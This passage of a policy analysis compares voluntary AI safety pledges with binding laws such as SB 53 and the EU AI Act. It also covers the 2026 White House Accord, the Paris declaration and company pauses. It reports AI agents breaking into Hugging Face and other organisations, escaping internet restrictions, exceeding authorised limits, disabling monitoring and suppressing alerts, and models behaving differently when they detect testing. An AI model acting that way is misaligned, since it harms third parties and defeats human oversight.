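Developers have sometimes given up time and revenue for safety, which is harder to dismiss than a policy document. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading developer paused, and Musk launched xAI the same year. In the summer and autumn of 2026, however, the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back several times. They announced most of these steps themselves, but the last one in the table became public through a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters also carried.

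| Month | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model wherever the work did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
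| August | Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training for several weeks and stopped external cyber evaluations | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly set up tests |
| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools | An agent in training had got round restrictions on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits |

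A pledge caused one of these acts only if the company would have behaved differently without it. The first act is the best candidate. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model at the Critical level. It restricted work on Astra before it was certain that the model had reached that level. But it did so less than three weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so it had other reasons to be careful.

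Anthropic paused six months after dropping its promise to pause, which is evidence against the idea that pledges were necessary. The other acts followed incidents or worrying test results, and a company whose agents have just attacked somebody else's computers has good reason to stop, regardless of what it has promised. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that OpenAI was also facing a class-action lawsuit over the attack by the end of September. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

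Pledges may still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI could recognise that Astra might be at the Critical level only because its framework defined that level and it employed people to test for it. The evidence can't settle how much this contributed. A clearer case would be a company that stopped at a threshold in its framework when nothing had gone wrong and its rivals were catching up.

The companies' proposals suggest that they don't expect to hold back alone for long. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Neither company promised to slow down if the other did not.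 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

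The one-page document describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team and an external auditor each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from both. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way of enforcing it.

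The original Accord set no dates. On 3 December members of the president's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and the White House announced some. The Standard carried the details in a Reuters report:

- By 31 December 2026, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls.
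- By the same January date, each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates are an improvement, because a missed deadline is easier to spot than a weak safeguard. A company that has hired no auditor by January can't claim to have kept its promise. But the steps cover procedures, not results, which was also a weakness of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The wording on the board committee is weaker still, since a company that fails to hold a meeting can say that it aimed to.

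Each company can also choose its own auditor. The Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to criticise it, and the reports go to the company's board. The signatories did promise to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could reduce the problem if they publish them.

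The government could do the checking instead, but it may be reluctant to announce that a signatory has broken the Accord, which it has presented as its own achievement. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead its AI task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which adopted a charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The Commerce Department's technical centre for AI standards is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, raising concerns about its independence.

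The threat of a law could also support the Accord. Its text allows for its measures to become law later, and a breach might make that more likely. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Duball quotes the Speaker of the House calling consensus on it "elusive". In Segerson and Miceli's terms, the legislative threat is currently weak. The Accord's supporters see the lack of legal duties as an advantage. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

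### The Paris declaration

Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a broader set of promises, the French-led *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The governments included France, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or China. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the declaration and the Accord. Microsoft signed only the declaration, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the Accord.

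The developers pledged to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise goes beyond many earlier ones, which concerned models about to be released, and it covers the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. Governments, researchers and developers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format so that outsiders could compare models.

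Many of these promises are hard to test because they are qualified, and none has a deadline. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the force of that commitment depends on whether a country has any.

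Critics focused on the lack of enforcement. The Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. The critics are right that there is no penalty, but the repository of test results could still be useful. If it appears in a standard format, a company that publishes nothing will be easier to spot than it was when Wang and colleagues had to search through hundreds of company documents.

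### Who would notice a breach, and what would it cost?

None of these pledges carries a legal penalty of its own, though some laws now give parts of the companies' frameworks legal force. Where no legal penalty applies, only a loss of standing can deter a breach. If a company would gain 2 from a breach and the probability of detection is 0.8, it keeps its word only if it would lose at least 2.5 in standing when caught. If the probability is 0.2, that loss must be at least 10.

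| Pledge | Who could detect a breach | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|
| White House 2023: report publicly on models | Anyone who reads the reports | Criticism from researchers and the press |
| White House 2023: protect model weights | Staff, or the public after a theft | Little unless there is a theft |
| Seoul 2024: publish a framework on time | Anyone | Criticism, and little sign of lost business so far |
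| Seoul 2024: hold back a model with intolerable risks | Staff, and outside testers whom the company admits | Resignations and bad publicity, and much more after a disaster |
| Companies' own frameworks | Staff, outside testers, and readers who compare versions | Standing with staff and customers, but less if the company revises the framework first |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators | The evaluators, and anyone who asks whether they are there | Standing with the public and with the other company |
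| White House Accord 2026 | The company's own auditor and board committee; anyone, if it announces no auditor | Standing with the White House, and a slightly higher chance of a law |
| Paris declaration 2026 | Anyone, for published test results; national authorities, where they have standards | Standing with the governments that signed |

Some of the newest promises are hard for even the companies themselves to check. In the Accord, developers promise to make sure their models don't hack into other systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out that they were responsible until 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations in tests going back to April. In each case, a company could honestly have reported that it was keeping such a promise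 when it wasn't.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so an auditor might miss how they behave otherwise. This problem applies to legal rules as well as pledges, since a regulator would rely on much the same tests. Rost also compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by the leading developers the weakest in design. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and he acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of weak institutions from the effect of more capable AI.

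Staff are often best placed to notice when a developer breaks a pledge. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. The public learned of those warnings only after the attack. In the Paris declaration, governments promise confidential channels for employees to raise concerns without legal or professional retaliation. If the signatories provide these channels, breaches of every pledge in the table could become more likely to be detected. However, the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, hasn't signed.

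## Are binding AI rules more costly to break than pledges?

A developer that breaks a pledge loses standing. If a law repeats the pledge, the developer also faces a fine, so the consequences of breaking it should be worse. But the fine can be tiny for the largest AI developers. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a violation of its AI safety law, while the European Union can fine it 3 per cent of annual turnover. The most serious legal action against a developer in 2026 relied on older laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance.

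### AI laws and their penalties

The table compares three laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. Two columns define those models by the number of calculations, or operations, used to train them.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
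| Who must comply | Developers of general-purpose models judged to pose large-scale risks, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same large developers as in California |
| How a breach comes to light | Incident reports, demands for information, the European Commission's own tests | Published reports, confidential summaries sent to the state, staff | Reports to a new state office, staff |
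| Maximum fine | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European Commission can fine a developer, demand access to its model, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

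The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. Because those summaries are confidential, outsiders can spot a missing release report much more easily than a careless internal assessment.

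Employees can help to fill that gap. The Act protects those who report dangers, and they can sue if the company retaliates. Otherwise only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but most of the definition requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably count only if the agents involved had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for attempts to get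 past a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Legislators had narrowed the law before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that do actual harm, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a first violation of that bill could have brought a fine of up to 10 per cent of what the developer had spent on computing power, and later violations up to 30 per cent. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the fine for a first violation could have reached $50 million.

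### Can a company still rewrite its own rules?

SB 53 makes part of a company's own policy legally binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, lists failure to comply with that framework among the violations that carry the fine. The framework must cover certain topics, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the safeguards that then apply, but the state does not set the thresholds.

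The company can also change the framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. As the Act is worded, it could relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

The fine may therefore make little difference to a company that wants to escape its own rule. In the earlier example, a company that stood to gain 2 would lose an expected 2.4 in standing by breaking the rule, but only 1 by openly revising it. A fine of 5 raises the expected loss from breaking the rule to 6.4, but the loss from revising it stays at 1, so the company revises it with or without the fine.

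SB 53 bars a company from quietly ignoring a framework it has left in place. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The EU's AI Act goes further because it directly imposes a duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a developer that weakened its framework would still owe that duty.

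Legal force may even have made one framework more demanding. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework written to meet both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers the four kinds of risk that the EU code singles out, including loss of control over a model. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, according to the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies. Here the law set some of the framework's content, whereas governments that take legal duties seriously often ask for softer terms.

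The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own frameworks. The first dispute, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI had not put in place the special safeguards this rating required against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous on this point and that it had no definitive test of whether a model could do so. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised, which is harder when the company wrote the rule for its own use.

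The second accusation, in September, is easier to check. OpenAI promised in its new framework to assign each model a risk tier from one to three in each of the four categories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations in 2026. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53. It also says that the Preparedness Framework, under which it did assess these models, remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. But the Act requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework, so OpenAI would have to show that its other published evaluations count as that summary.

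### How do the fines compare with the gains?

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $70 billion earns in about seven and a half minutes. The EU's maximum, 3 per cent of annual revenue, would be $2.1 billion for that developer, or about 11 days of revenue. One unconfirmed press report put OpenAI's recent revenue, scaled up to a full year, near $70 billion in September 2026.

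The next table compares these fines with three hypothetical gains from a breach. The third column assumes that the state detects every violation. The gains are mostly extra revenue, so the extra profit would be smaller.

| Breach | Gain | Number of $1 million fines that would cancel it | Chance of a $2.1 billion fine that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping outside tests | $5 million | 5 | 0.2% |
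| Releasing a model a month early, which adds 5% to revenue | $292 million | 292 | 14% |
| Releasing a model three months early, which adds 10% to revenue | $1.75 billion | 1,750 | 83% |

California's fine is large enough to make a company publish a report, since skipping the report saves very little. On its own, the fine is far too small to affect whether the company releases a model. The EU's fine could affect that decision if violations were fairly likely to be detected.

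The EU's fine is a weaker deterrent for a fast-growing developer, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If the developer's revenue had been $20 billion the year before, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or about three days of its current revenue. Even if detection were certain, that would be less than the gain from releasing a model three months early.

These sums leave out much of the breaking cost (c). A developer may lose more from an order to withdraw its models than from a fine. If a fifth of its revenue came from Europe, a month's withdrawal there would cost it about $1.2 billion. The law firm Steptoe warns that breaching SB 53 could also damage developers' goodwill with the public. A finding by a court or regulator should do more damage than a campaigner's accusation, because it gives customers and investors the same answer on whether the developer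 broke the rules.

### When older laws give a pledge legal force

Companies may not mislead consumers, so a developer can break the law by advertising a safeguard it doesn't use, even if its commitment to that safeguard was only a pledge. Deception law covers claims about the present more easily than promises about the future. A company that says it monitors every test when it monitors none has made a false claim, but one that sincerely promised to spend more on safety and later changed its mind has usually not deceived anyone.

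The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law on deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents.

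The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. Breaking a pledge can thus leave a company under a binding order that is much more expensive to break.

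California went further on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but doesn't mention SB 53.

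Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also seeking civil penalties, which the unfair competition law caps at $2,500 per violation, but a court may count many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing under this law and a related advertising law. An old law with a small maximum per violation can therefore produce a larger total penalty than SB 53.

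OpenAI told CBS News that California's suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It says it has strengthened its safeguards and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incident. The state has yet to prove its claims.

The investigation shows how legal powers can raise the detection probability (q). Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public or redacted material, so a legal demand for information doesn't guarantee a full answer.

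The suit could also make developers less open. The Associated Press reports that Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The suit could also discourage safety promises, since a company that makes none is harder to accuse of deception.

Investors can sue too. American securities law forbids companies from misleading them about anything that would matter to their investment decisions, which could include a company's safety record. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague boasts. The law also gives listed companies some protection for honest forecasts, but not for those made in an initial public offering. A safety pledge that a developer repeats in such an offering could therefore become riskier to break.

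A company can also accept a duty by agreement. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general so that it could restructure. The memorandum required it to appoint, within a year, one more director who sat on the board of its nonprofit foundation but not on the board of the business. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the minimum, but notes that only two of the foundation's eleven directors are not also on the business's board. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) also sees warning signs that the nonprofit isn't overseeing the business independently enough. OpenAI met the requirement that could be checked by counting directors, but its promise of independent oversight takes judgement to assess and is still disputed.

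Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI in 2015, sued it in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed their commitment to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. By June 2026 his claims had failed, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. One failed suit doesn't settle whether a founding promise can bind a company, since a claim may fail because the promise was too vague, the wrong person sued, or the suit came too late. But these obstacles give outsiders little reason to rely on a promise they could enforce only in court.

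People with no special connection to OpenAI face the same obstacles. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii says he wants a court to pause the company's products there until it adopts safeguards it has called necessary. One of his demands is that OpenAI restore its promise to devote 20 per cent of its resources to safety research. OpenAI made that promise to the public, so it is hard for any one person to claim it as a contract.

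### What authorities have done so far

No authority has announced a fine under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The main public actions against developers rely on other laws.

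| Date | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California opened an investigation | Sexual images that people made with xAI's Grok without the subjects' consent |
| June 2026 | Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deception, negligence and public nuisance involving ChatGPT |
| After July 2026 | A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack |
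| September 2026 | California announced a formal investigation, followed within weeks by a subpoena | The Hugging Face attack and other security incidents |
| Autumn 2026 | The FTC investigated several AI companies | Unfair or deceptive practices |
| November 2026 | California sued OpenAI | Safety of its testing and what it told the public |

By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), and its Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable. A company can absorb a fine that would ruin an executive, so personal liability could deter a breach that the same fine on the company would not.

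Rost judges a governance system's accountability partly by whether an independent body has shown that it will impose consequences. No such body has yet done so under the AI safety laws. The absence of fines proves little by itself, but here a watchdog has named specific violations and the state has not publicly ruled on them.

### Laws that legislators postpone or override

A company can lobby legislators to repeal a statute, though it cannot repeal one itself. The expected fine therefore depends on the chance that the law will still apply when a case reaches court. Suppose the fine is 5, the loss of standing is 1 and the probability of detection is 0.4. The expected penalty is then 0.4 × (5 + 1) = 2.4, enough to deter a company that would gain 2 by breaking its promise. If the law has only a 50% chance of surviving, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 × (2.5 + 1) = 1.4, which is less than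 the gain, so the company breaks its promise.

Legislators often change AI laws before companies have to obey them. The EU planned to apply its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026, but in July it postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. These rules are separate from the duties in the first table. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and a year later moved its start from February to June 2026. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then agreed with the governor to cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

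The US federal government can also override, or pre-empt, state law. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) counts three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a company deciding how seriously to take SB 53 has to consider how long that law will last.

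A federal law would not necessarily weaken the rules. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would still violate SB 53. But Congress could also pre-empt state laws without replacing them, which would leave only developers' pledges and the older laws on deception.

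Even with these risks, a statute is usually harder to withdraw than a pledge. A legislature must vote publicly to repeal a statute, and opponents have time to organise, while a company can change its framework at a board meeting.

### The case for flexible pledges

Companies can revise a pledge as soon as they learn something new, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. Companies can also hold themselves to stricter standards than the law does. In September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026), although no American statute had set that bar.

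Binding rules may also protect the companies that already lead. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 might help it keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to argue for rules that shut out rivals.

Some opponents of new rules think existing law is enough. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that security laws would already punish a negligent company, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Their argument is stronger when the harm could be irreversible or too large for the company to pay for.

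The other two objections are partly right, but a statute can largely address both. California's $500 million revenue threshold exempts small companies from the framework duty, though it doesn't help a large newcomer. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and developers can update their frameworks whenever they like. That freedom creates a harder problem, because a company can drop a safeguard as quickly as it can add one, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is ahead.

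A law could let a developer tighten its framework at once but require it to publish any relaxation 90 days before relying on it. If the company would gain 2 by revising a rule immediately but only 0.5 after the wait, it would do better to keep the rule, because revising it would lose the company 1 in standing. The delay would also give regulators and staff time to object. It wouldn't strengthen a framework that was weak from the start, so the law would still have to set a minimum standard, as the EU's does.
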